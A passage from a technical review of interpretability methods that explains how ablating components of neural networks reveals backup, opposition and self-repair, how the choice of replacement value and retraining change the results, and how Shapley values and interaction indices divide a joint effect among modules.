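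They then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero on 500 new examples. In all five models, removing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate and removing the resisting heads raised it. For example, removing the driving heads alone reduced hallucination about absent objects from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing random heads changed little. Removing both the driving and resisting heads gave a rate between those from removing each group alone, often close to the original rate or above it. Someone who ran only this joint ablation could easily have concluded that these heads had little to do with hallucination.

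These results show opposition, but we can't determine from them whether the groups also interact. The joint ablation removed 30 heads from each group, while the separate ablation of driving heads seems to have removed between 47 and 64 in three of the models. Because the three conditions don't remove the same sets of heads, an interaction calculated from them would be unreliable.

A component that opposes the right answer on one test may be useful elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues built a system that switches off the driving heads only when it detects a false premise. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed in three models, but it fell from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3-8B and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B. The researchers suggest that the detector may have made mistakes or that the driving heads in those models may have other functions.

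Opposition in GPT-2 small does involve an interaction. Two heads push the model towards the wrong name on the name task, with individual effects of −1.25 and −0.83. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed one of the steering heads, these effects halved to −0.62 and −0.41. When they removed the three primary heads instead, the effect of the first became positive, at +0.27. The harm these heads do therefore depends on what other heads contribute, which makes the interaction positive, as it is for backup.

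As a result, a network can appear to have more backup than it does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a breakdown of how much each group of heads contributes directly to the preference for the right name, leaving out any influence through later layers:

| Heads | Intact model | Primary heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

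Losing the primary heads took away 2.52. The documented backups made up 1.11 of this and the other heads made up 1.17, so slightly more than half of the compensation by attention heads came from outside the backups. In the intact model, those other heads had on balance pushed towards the wrong name, and much of their compensation was this opposition disappearing.

### Repair or proportional response

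Researchers often call this kind of compensation self-repair, although the weights stay fixed during an ablation and later components only compute on different input. Researchers disagree about whether some components stay idle until another fails or respond to that component all along.

In the best-known early finding, from 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B and found that other layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. They also found opposition, in that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the model's leading answer. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation, which they called self-repair, to two sources. One was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so can amplify what remains after an ablation. The other was a small number of neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when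 it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components respond in proportion to a signal from an earlier component, even in the intact model. An ablation reduces that signal, so the response changes with it.

An ordinary ablation tests a model only with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on at some threshold from one that responds gradually. The researchers therefore varied the signal in steps. They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in a single detail, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

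For each pair, let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's two activations and $\Delta$ the difference between them. The researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value for the statement. At $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value for the opposite statement. At each step, the researchers measured what a later component contributed by swapping its activation for the one it had on the other statement. If the later component responds in proportion, its contribution follows a straight line:

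$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is the strength and direction of the response. If a component switched on only after some amount of damage, the plot would be flat at first and then rise.

This formula describes all the causes of interaction together. If we treat $\lambda = 0$ as ablating the core's signal, a later component's contribution changes from $\text{own} + \gamma$ to $\text{own}$. This change, $-\gamma$, serves as the component's interaction with the core. A component with a positive $\gamma$ passes the core's signal on, so the interaction is negative, as in dependence. A component with a negative $\gamma$ contributes more as the signal weakens, so the interaction is positive. In the intact model, that component may have opposed the right answer or helped a little, depending on the size of $\text{own}$.

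Of the 81 later components tested, mostly single neurons or similarly small units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers fitted each line at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. A component's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights lined up with the core's output weights, as we would expect if the connection exists before any ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

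The results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* fit this account fairly well, even though that paper describes the backups as dormant. Its researchers reduced the output of the three primary heads in steps of a quarter and measured the average effect of ablating a backup head at each step:

| Reduction in primary heads | Average effect of a backup head |
|---|---|
| none | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
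| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The backups already have an effect in the intact model, and each step adds almost the same amount, with no sign of a threshold.

Both sets of results are averages over many prompts, though, and the table also averages over heads. If individual heads switched on at different points for different prompts, the average could still look like a smooth line. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth curves, and that the response levels off beyond $\lambda = -1$. Their main evidence comes from one task, measured at a single position in the text. They also chose the components to test by looking for neurons whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the high share of negative slopes may not be typical.

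How much normalisation contributes is also unsettled. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, holding the normalisation scale fixed removed about a fifth of the increase in the backups' effects. The two figures come from different tasks and measures, but both suggest that normalisation plays a minor part.

The evidence so far favors a gradual response, though three of the ten heads and 13 of the 81 smaller units tested did not fit the rule. The difference matters mainly for prediction. If compensation is proportional, slightly weakening a component would reveal which others compensate for it and roughly how much they would after a full ablation, whereas if compensation has a threshold, only a large intervention would reveal it. The interaction measured by a full ablation is the same in both cases.

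### What carries over to built-in modules

Whether encoders, experts and memory components interact as strongly as attention heads depends on how the rest of the model combines their outputs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction between one component and the routes that bypass it. The same derivation works for two modules that run in parallel, such as an image encoder and a sound encoder. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the modules' outputs when someone ablates them, and suppose that neither module reads the other's output. If the score is a smooth function of the combined outputs, the interaction, with the sign used here, is

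$$I = -\,\delta_A^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of that function (its matrix of second derivatives) between the four states. The interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds to the outputs in a straight line, or if it handles each output separately and adds the results. It can be large only if the ablations change both outputs substantially and the rest of the model combines them in a curved way. When the response levels off, so that a second source of the same information adds less than the first, the interaction is positive. When the answer requires information from both modules, it is usually negative. Encoders can therefore show the same pattern as dependence even if neither feeds the other.

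Networks compiled by Tracr, a tool that turns short human-written programs into transformer weights, provide a useful comparison. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such networks and found no interaction in 99 of them, for any component or input tested. In the other 30, interactions were possible where an operation combined two quantities that both changed, for example by comparing two counts.

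Modules with clear boundaries can still interact strongly, as the attention heads of GPT-2 small do. Tracr's components also have clear boundaries, but Tracr gives each one a separate output channel and controls which components read it. Most modular models fix only the boundaries. Experts in a mixture-of-experts layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, and encoders usually feed one shared network, so training can make the modules overlap, depend on each other or oppose each other.

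The design can still indicate which of these to expect. Two encoders that receive related information, such as the sound of a voice and the movement of the speaker's lips, could back each other up. In an agent, the component that carries out a plan uses the planning component's output, so dependence is likely. If a module was added to a network whose weights stayed frozen, the network can't have learned to rely on it, but the module may have learned to duplicate or counteract something the network already did. Opposition is harder to anticipate from a design because designers rarely intend a module to make the answer worse.

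## How the method of removal changes the result

A module can be removed from a trained network in several ways, which the notation $v(S)$ does not distinguish. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value to substitute for a missing output. The experimenter must either choose a replacement or train a new model without the module. This choice can determine whether the module looks essential or useless.

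### Five meanings of "without module A"

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero. Attention heads and experts add their outputs to a running total, so a head or expert set to zero adds nothing. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. The component may never output zero in normal use.

Mean ablation replaces a module's output with its average over a set of inputs. This keeps the module's typical contribution and removes only the variation between inputs. The result depends on the chosen set, since an average over general text can differ from an average over the test prompts.

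Resample ablation replaces a module's output with its output on a different input, so the replacement is a value the module really produces. The other input can be random, or it can be a counterfactual, a near copy of the original that changes only the detail under study. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the names in a prompt but kept its template. A counterfactual leaves most of the information in place, so it tests whether the module carries the changed detail, not everything the module contributes.

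Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from a question: how well could the model have done without component A? Their answer is to replace A's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_A(x,a),\,M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when $a$ replaces A's output, and $L$ is the loss function. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so the search for it starts from the mean and proceeds by gradient descent.

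Optimal ablation never produces a larger loss than zero, mean or random resample ablation. Those three methods choose a replacement without regard to the current input, so the replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants. The average loss over a mixture can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which optimal ablation uses.

This loss compares the ablated model with the intact model, not with the correct answers. Any change in output, even an improvement, therefore counts as damage, and a harmful module can't have a negative measured effect. To get signed effects, an analyst can instead choose the constant that gives the best task score. The same proof then shows that any module that helps under optimal ablation also helps under the other three methods, and that any module that looks harmful under zero ablation looks at least as harmful under optimal ablation.

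Training a new model from the start without A avoids the need for a replacement value. Papers often call this ablation too, so a table labelled "ablation" may describe one trained model or several.

### When the replacement value does the damage

Suppose a model forecasts temperatures perfectly. Module A outputs 5 every day, and a later layer has learned to subtract 5. A carries no information about the weather, so it is neutral. But if we replace its output with 0, the later layer still subtracts 5 and every forecast is 5 degrees too low. The squared error rises from 0 to 25, so A looks essential.

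Replacing A's output with its mean can fail in the same way. Suppose A outputs 0 on half the days and 10 on the other half, for reasons unrelated to the weather, and the later layer uses only the distance between A's output and 5, which it subtracts from the forecast. That distance is always 5. The mean output is 5, a value A never produces, and its distance from 5 is 0. Under mean ablation, the layer therefore subtracts nothing, and every forecast is 5 degrees too high.

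In a third version, A supplies a real correction of +2 on half the days and −2 on the others. These are the average squared errors after each kind of ablation:

| Module A's output | Zero | Mean | Value from a random day | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 10, irrelevant to the forecast | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Real correction of +2 or −2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

In the last row, a value from a random day is right half the time and wrong by 4 degrees otherwise, which gives an average squared error of 8. Li and Janson would attribute 4 of this to deletion, the loss of information that A supplied, and the other 4 to what they call spoofing, in which the replacement introduces false or inconsistent information.

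For the median attention head or feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small on the name task, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. Most of the damage in the usual tests therefore came from the replacement values. The ranking of components also changed. Rankings from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with those from counterfactual prompts, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

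Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because any value may convey something to later layers. It also tests only whether a constant can replace a module, not whether the module can be deleted with nothing in its place. In the first weather example, the best constant is 5, and the forecasts stay correct only because that constant remains. An engineer who deletes a module based on mean or optimal ablation has to leave the constant in its place.

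The dose scale that Ahmad and colleagues used to study self-repair shows how badly zero can miss a neutral value. On that scale, $\lambda = 1$ is a neuron's normal signal and $\lambda = 0$ is no signal about which of two statements the model is reading. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ puts it at

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.5 on a true statement and 4.5 on the matching false one. Setting it to 5 removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives $\lambda = -10$ on the true statement and $\lambda = 10$ on the false one, which is a signal ten times the normal strength that always points to "false".

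Mean ablation was neutral on average in the experiments, but not for every pair of statements. When a neuron's activations on the two statements are close together, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint is large compared with the difference between them.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Zero ablation doesn't always make components look more important. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a test that kept only a circuit and replaced every other component. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros but in 3% when they came from other inputs. Many of the other components worked against the predicted answer, and setting them to zero removed that effect. The 33% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the circuit can do.

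The choice of replacement can also determine whether backup appears. Suppose training sometimes sets B's output to zero at random, a technique called dropout, and module C learns to take over when that happens. Zero ablation of B then triggers the backup and makes B look dispensable. Resampling, which replaces B's output with its value from another input, does not trigger the backup, so C stays inactive and performance falls. Both results are correct, but zero ablation tests a failure that C can detect, while resampling tests the effect of plausible but wrong information from B.

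Some findings hold across methods. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested recall of facts. The first feed-forward layer ranked first whether its output was replaced with zero, mean or swapped values, though the sizes of the effects differed. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports almost no difference between using zero and using the overall mean, but it replaced weights instead of outputs, and the mean weights were very close to zero.

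*Conditional Co-Ablation* found that how well individual ablation identifies backup heads depends on the replacement value. Individual ablation ranked a known backup head above a random other head only 60.3% of the time with zero, 69.1% with resampled values, and 75.3% with the mean. The ranking that accounts for the loss of the primary heads stayed stable across replacements.

### Patching and zero ablation of the same circuit

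Patching means copying a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another. It can give a different result from zero ablation even when no modules interact. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a model whose score is a sum of separate contributions. Patching changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, while zero ablation changes it by the size of the contribution on the current input, and neither change limits how large the other can be.

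For example, suppose a positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". The rest of the model always adds 0.5, and each of two modules adds 1 on input X and subtracts 1 on input Y. The scores are 2.5 on X and −1.5 on Y. Copying either module's output from X into the run on Y raises the score by 2, to 0.5, which reverses the answer. Setting that module to zero on Y raises the score by only 1, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Zeroing it on X doesn't change the answer either. Each module therefore seems decisive under patching but unnecessary under zero ablation, even though the two modules don't interact in their effect on the score.

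Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared the two operations in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The test used five pairs of prompts, with the giver and recipient of an item swapped within each pair. For each pair, Khemais searched 364 attention heads and feed-forward layers for the six that, when patched together, restored the most of the original preference between the names. Khemais then set the same six components to zero on the original prompt.

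The gap between the patching effect and the ablation effect ranged from 0.224 to 0.852. A patching effect of 1 means that patching restored the whole preference. The smallest gap came from the pair on which the search worked least well, where patching restored only 0.673 of the preference. On the pair with the largest gap, patching restored all of it.

Khemais treats these figures as evidence that the gap is real, but not as quantitative confirmation of the theory, which doesn't predict how large the gap should be. The figures come from one model, one task and five pairs of prompts.

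The gap also can't be attributed to the replacement value alone. Patching restored the circuit while the rest of the model ran on the swapped prompt, which is close to measuring the circuit's effect on its own. Zero ablation measured the circuit's joint effect by removing it from the otherwise intact model. If the circuit interacts with the remaining components, the two results would differ even with the same replacement value.

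### When ablation removes more than the module

Ablation and retraining can give results that differ by about a factor of ten, even when the ablation uses no replacement value. Tian (2026) showed this in *Beyond receptive fields* with networks that label every position in a sequence of 4,096. In the main experiments, each sequence was a simulated stretch of chromosome, and the network had to identify which of two populations each position came from.

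The network was a stack of nine convolutional blocks, which combine information from nearby positions. The first block covers a window of 9 positions, and the full stack covers 2,049. Tian removed the eight later blocks together to measure their contribution, because the remaining blocks can compensate when only one is removed. Each block adds its output to a running total, so ablating a block passes the total on unchanged.

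But the blocks also contain normalization layers, which rescale activations using their mean and spread. If a layer calculates these statistics over the whole sequence, every position receives a summary of the entire input, however narrow the convolutional window. That summary is very useful here because the label rarely changes within a sequence (about 0.3 times on average).

Tian varied the normalization while keeping the task, data, random seeds and the rest of the architecture the same. At one level of difficulty, removing the eight blocks had these costs, averaged over three training runs:

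| Normalization statistics | Accuracy lost by ablation | Accuracy lost by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Calculated at each position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Fixed after training | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Calculated along the sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Calculated along the sequence and across channels | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the full network labels 96.1% of positions correctly. Ablation cuts this to about 55%, barely better than guessing between two labels. Yet a network trained from the start with only the first block reaches 91.6%.

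Tian's explanation is that ablation removes the later blocks' normalization layers along with their convolutions. This cuts part of the path that carries the summary, and the first block's weights have not adapted to working without it. A new network learns to get the summary from the normalization layers it still has. In the first three rows, ordinary compensation and adaptation produce a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.3, which supports this explanation.

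Across all five levels of difficulty, with statistics calculated along the sequence and across channels, accuracy fell by 0.351 with ablation and by 0.042 with retraining, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genetic sequences, it fell by 0.292 and 0.018, a ratio of 16.1. The second ratio is best read as a rough estimate because it has a small denominator and comes from only three training runs.

The two methods also differed in how much the effect of removal grew with task difficulty. In another test, Tian removed only the blocks with the longest reach and measured how much of the network's accuracy above chance remained. As the task became harder, this share fell from 79% to 28% under ablation, but only from 97% to 90% under retraining. An analyst who used ablation alone would conclude that harder tasks depend much more on long-range blocks.

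The result depends on labels coming in long runs. When labels changed about ten times per sequence, the performance loss measured by retraining rose from 0.045 to 0.169, because the summary was less informative. Tian recommends repeating the attribution on a network whose normalization doesn't run along the sequence. If the conclusion changes, the original figure included the contribution of the normalization path as well as that of the blocks.

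### Use after training and need during training

Ablating a module tests whether a trained model uses it, while retraining without the module tests whether the model needs it to learn the task. The results differ when another part could have learned the same job but didn't because the module already did it. Suppose a model relies only on its sound encoder to recognise speech, although its image encoder could have learned to do so equally well by reading lips. Ablating the sound encoder ruins the model's performance, but a model retrained without it may do just as well as the original.

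Retraining without a module can also lower performance when ablating it does not, because the module might have helped the rest of the network learn and then become redundant. Some design choices, such as the differential loss in the robot controller DCDP, exist only during training, so only retraining can test them.

*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) draws the same distinction for the input features of models that analyse telescope data. Methods applied to a trained model show which features it relies on, while retraining without a feature shows how much worse the model would perform without it. Retraining also avoids testing a network on combinations of values that were not in its training data.

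However, each retrained version is a different network, so chance differences between training runs can look like effects of the module. Retraining without a module can also change the model's size. Tian's full stack had 226,177 parameters, while the one-block version had 26,497. A drop in performance after retraining could come from the smaller size, unless the designers enlarge the rest of the model to compensate.

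These methods support different claims:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The trained model uses what A supplies about the current input | Best constant, with the mean as a cheaper approximation |
| A carries one particular detail | Output from a matched input that differs only in that detail |
| We can delete A from this model | The exact deletion planned, including any constant left in A's place |
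| This design needs A to learn the task | Retraining without A, repeated over several runs |

### Individual and joint effects need the same method

The interaction combines four scores, and it is meaningful only if all four follow the same rule for removing a module. Suppose two modules work independently. Mean ablation lowers the score by 1 point when either module is removed and by 2 when both are, while zero ablation lowers it by 6 and 12. Both methods correctly give an interaction of 0. But subtracting the individual effects under mean ablation from the joint effect under zero ablation gives 12 − 1 − 1 = 10, which looks like strong backup. The opposite combination gives 2 − 6 − 6 = −10, which looks like dependence.

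Ablation and retraining results can't be mixed either, because the two methods can give different interactions that are both correct. Suppose the full model scores 10, and ablating either module or both lowers the score to 0. The interaction, which is the joint drop minus the two individual drops, is then 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. If a model retrained with either module alone scores 10, but one retrained with neither scores 0, the interaction is 10 − 0 − 0 = +10. The results differ because the trained modules depend on each other, although either could have learned to do the whole task alone.

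In optimal ablation, the best constants depend on which components are missing, as Li and Janson note, so the analyst should fit them again for the joint ablation. Reusing the constants from the individual ablations can increase the joint effect but never reduce it, which biases the interaction towards backup.

With resampling, the random choice of replacement can create a difference between runs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this by drawing one replacement for each head and using it both in the intact model and after removing the primary heads.

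A joint ablation requires a choice that individual ablations don't. If we replace the outputs of an image encoder and a sound encoder with outputs from other videos, we can take both replacements from the same video or from two different ones. If they come from the same video, the picture and sound are wrong but still match each other. If they come from different videos, the picture and sound also conflict with each other, which may lower the score further and change the interaction.

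## Dividing a joint effect among several modules

Each module can be present or absent, so a model with $n$ modules has $2^n$ states. Individual ablation covers only the intact model and the $n$ versions with one module missing, which makes $n + 1$ states. With 5 modules that is 6 states out of 32, and with 20 modules it is 21 out of about a million.

If some states are missing, a large joint effect can go undetected. In the earlier three-module example, A and B were interchangeable and C always added 5 points. The intact model scored 85, the versions without A or without B also scored 85, and the version without C scored 80. A model in which A and B do nothing, C adds 5 points, and the remainder scores 80 by itself would produce the same four scores. Removing A and B together lowers the score by 30 points in the first model and has no effect in the second, but no analysis of those four scores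 could distinguish the two models.

In the first model, removing all three modules lowers performance by 35 points, while the individual effects add up to only 5. Dividing the full 35 points among the modules requires measurements of the other states and a rule for combining them.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. Applied to modules, it starts from the model with none of them and adds them back in some order, crediting each module with the change in score when it arrives. It then averages each module's credit over all possible orders. For the three-module example, there are six orders:

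| Order of adding | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| **Average** | **15** | **15** | **5** |

The Shapley values are therefore 15, 15 and 5, whereas the individual effects are 0, 0 and 5. The credits in each row add up to the joint effect of all the modules, here 35, so the Shapley values always do too.

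Many orders share the same marginal effect, since A's credit depends only on which modules came before it. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ modules and $S$ is a set of modules that doesn't include module $i$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in $S$ come before $i$.

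With two modules, A arrives first in half the orders and second in the other half. Its effect is $e_A + I$ when B is absent and $e_A$ when B is present, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_A + I) + \tfrac{1}{2}e_A = e_A + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

With two modules, each module's Shapley value is its individual effect plus half the interaction. In the first two-module example, where the individual effects were −2 and 2 and the interaction was 20, A's value is 8 and B's is 12. In larger models where modules interact only in pairs, a module's value is its individual effect plus half of every interaction it takes part in. In the three-module example, A has an individual effect of 0 and an interaction of 30 with B, so its value is 15.

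Computing an exact Shapley value normally requires results for every state. The table for the robot controller DCDP covers only five of the eight states, so it doesn't contain enough data to compute Shapley values.

### What the average hides

Very different pairs of modules can have the same Shapley values. In each of these invented models, both modules together add 10 points:

| Relation between A and B | A's individual effect | A's effect alone | Interaction | A's Shapley value |
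|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the whole job | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| Each adds 5 independently | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| They work only as a pair | 10 | 0 | −10 | 5 |

B's figures are the same as A's. Deleting one module would lose nothing in the first model, half the gain in the second, and all of it in the third, yet the Shapley value is 5 each time. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first case, with two identical models in place of modules, to prove that a component can have a positive Shapley value without adding anything its peer lacks.

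The average also includes states that the deployed model may never enter. Each possible number of other modules present gets the same total weight, so A's individual effect in the full model has a weight of $1/n$ in its Shapley value. With ten modules, that is a tenth, the same weight as A's effect when all nine others are missing. A network that always had ten modules in training may behave strangely with one or two, and this affects the credit each module gets. Averaging over these states makes sense if modules fail or get switched off in combinations, but most of the states are irrelevant to deciding whether to delete A from a model that will keep the other nine.

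Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, address redundancy among the input variables of a statistical model. In one example, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. Anyone who knows $X_3$ gains nothing from the other two variables, yet they receive 39% of the total Shapley credit. Zheng and Raskutti therefore replace the average with the minimum, the smallest gain a variable provides in any state. In the three-module example, the minimum is 0 for A and B and 5 for C.

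This works only under a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which requires that a variable that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Modules that depend on each other break this condition. In the last row of the table, A adds nothing alone but 10 points once B is present, so its minimum is 0 even though the model needs it. Where the condition holds, the minimum is 0 exactly when the individual effect is 0, which a single ablation can measure. Zheng and Raskutti favor the minimum largely because it gives more stable estimates from limited data, but this matters less when an engineer can run the model without the module. Using the minimum also does not guard against deleting A and B together.

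### Reporting interactions beside the shares

Reporting the interaction along with the Shapley values lets a reader tell the three models in the table apart. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) argues for doing the same with input features, on the grounds that individual Shapley values can't reveal redundancy or synergy (components achieving more together than separately).

With more than two modules, the interaction between A and B may depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over those states. With the sign used here, it is

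$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) + v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives this formula with the opposite sign, so a positive value there means synergy. In the three-module example, the index is 30 for A and B and 0 for the other two pairs. An engineer can tell from these values and the shares of 15, 15 and 5 that A and B are substitutes. The shapiq library computes the index and several variants for any model, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026).

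A pairwise index can still mislead when three modules interact. Suppose A, B and C add 30 points when all three are present and nothing otherwise. A and B then have an interaction of −30 when C is present and 0 when it is absent, so their average interaction is −15. A pair whose interaction is −15 whether or not C is present would get the same index. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an outcome that depends on three inputs jointly. The Shapley interaction index spread the three-way effect over the pairs, while a variant, the Shapley–Taylor index, gave every pair zero. Reporting the pair's interaction separately with C present and with C absent avoids both problems.

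An engineer who can't test every state can still measure each pair's interaction in the otherwise intact model. This takes $n(n-1)/2$ runs beyond the individual ablations. With ten modules, that is 45 additional runs, while testing every state would take 1,024.

### Sampling orders of removal

A module's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate. For each sampled order, the analyst removes the modules one by one and records the drop in score at each step. Removing modules in one order produces the same partial models as adding them in reverse, so the average over all orders is the same either way. Each order takes at most $n - 1$ new runs, because all orders share the intact model and the model with no modules.

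The standard error is the standard deviation of a module's credits divided by the square root of the number of orders. In the three-module example, A's credit is 30 or 0, with a standard deviation of 15, so 100 orders give a standard error of 1.5. Noise in the scores increases the standard error.

The individual credits are worth keeping because they reveal interactions without further runs. C's credit is always 5, while A's is 30 when A is added before B and 0 when it is added after. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) uses this kind of variation to test for redundancy and synergy.

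The neuroscientists Fakhar and Hilgetag used this sampling method on a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen both the network's connections and their strengths. It received 12 numbers that summarised two frames of the game and chose among six actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. The researchers lesioned (silenced) each neuron and each connection individually, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, because 19 neurons have 524,288 possible combinations.

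The two methods disagreed about which neurons mattered most and which did harm. Negative numbers are the labels of input neurons:

| | One lesion at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Neurons that lower the score | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | ranked first | ranked first |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | minor | large and negative |

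Neuron 0's connections explain the last two rows. This neuron stands for "no action". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection lets neuron 0 dominate, and the player freezes. Cutting only the input does no harm, and neither does cutting both.

If $d$ is the loss from freezing, the individual effects are $d$ for the self-connection and 0 for the input, and their joint effect is 0, so the interaction is $-d$. If we consider only these two connections, the Shapley values are $d/2$ for the self-connection and $-d/2$ for the input. The input's share is negative because the input does harm once the self-connection is removed, which never happens in the working network. Neuroscientists have seen similar reversals in animals, where a second lesion restores a function that the first one disrupted.

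These two connections don't explain why neuron 0 ranked first, since silencing the neuron removes both at once. Its individual effect was near zero, so its high rank must come from states in which other neurons were missing too. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the single-lesion results as biased, which is fair if the aim is to divide credit. But the single lesion is the better test of whether the working network needs neuron 0, and by that test it hardly does.

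In the same experiment, lesions that lowered the score more also caused larger changes in the correlations between neurons' activity. This agreement can inspire too much confidence in the single-lesion ranking, because both measurements came from the same single lesions and provide no evidence of what happens when several parts are missing.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

For a network with thousands of components, even sampling orders is expensive, because each order removes every component in turn. A cheaper option is COAR (component attribution via regression), the method that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024 and applied to the 2,306 filters of an image classifier. It fits a linear model to the outputs from many random ablations:

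$$\hat{v} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it is ablated, and $w_i$ is its estimated contribution.

The researchers also applied COAR to a larger classifier with 22,720 filters. For each image, they removed a random 5% of the filters 100,000 times, then tested the fit on new random sets of the same size. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up individual ablation effects. On the smaller classifier, where they fitted COAR with 10% of the filters removed, the correlation was 0.74, and it fell only to 0.68 when they removed 15% in testing.

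These coefficients are not Shapley values, because they depend on how much of the network each run removes. Suppose we remove each module in the three-module example independently with probability $p$ and fit the linear model to a very large number of runs. A contributes 30 points when B is absent and nothing when B is present, so its coefficient is $30p$:

| Share of modules removed | A and B, each | C |
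|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 |

C ranks first when $p$ is below one-sixth, and A and B rank first when it is above. At a low removal rate, the model stays close to its normal state and the coefficients stay close to individual effects. Raising the rate makes the coefficients reflect more of the interactions, but the network being tested is then badly damaged.

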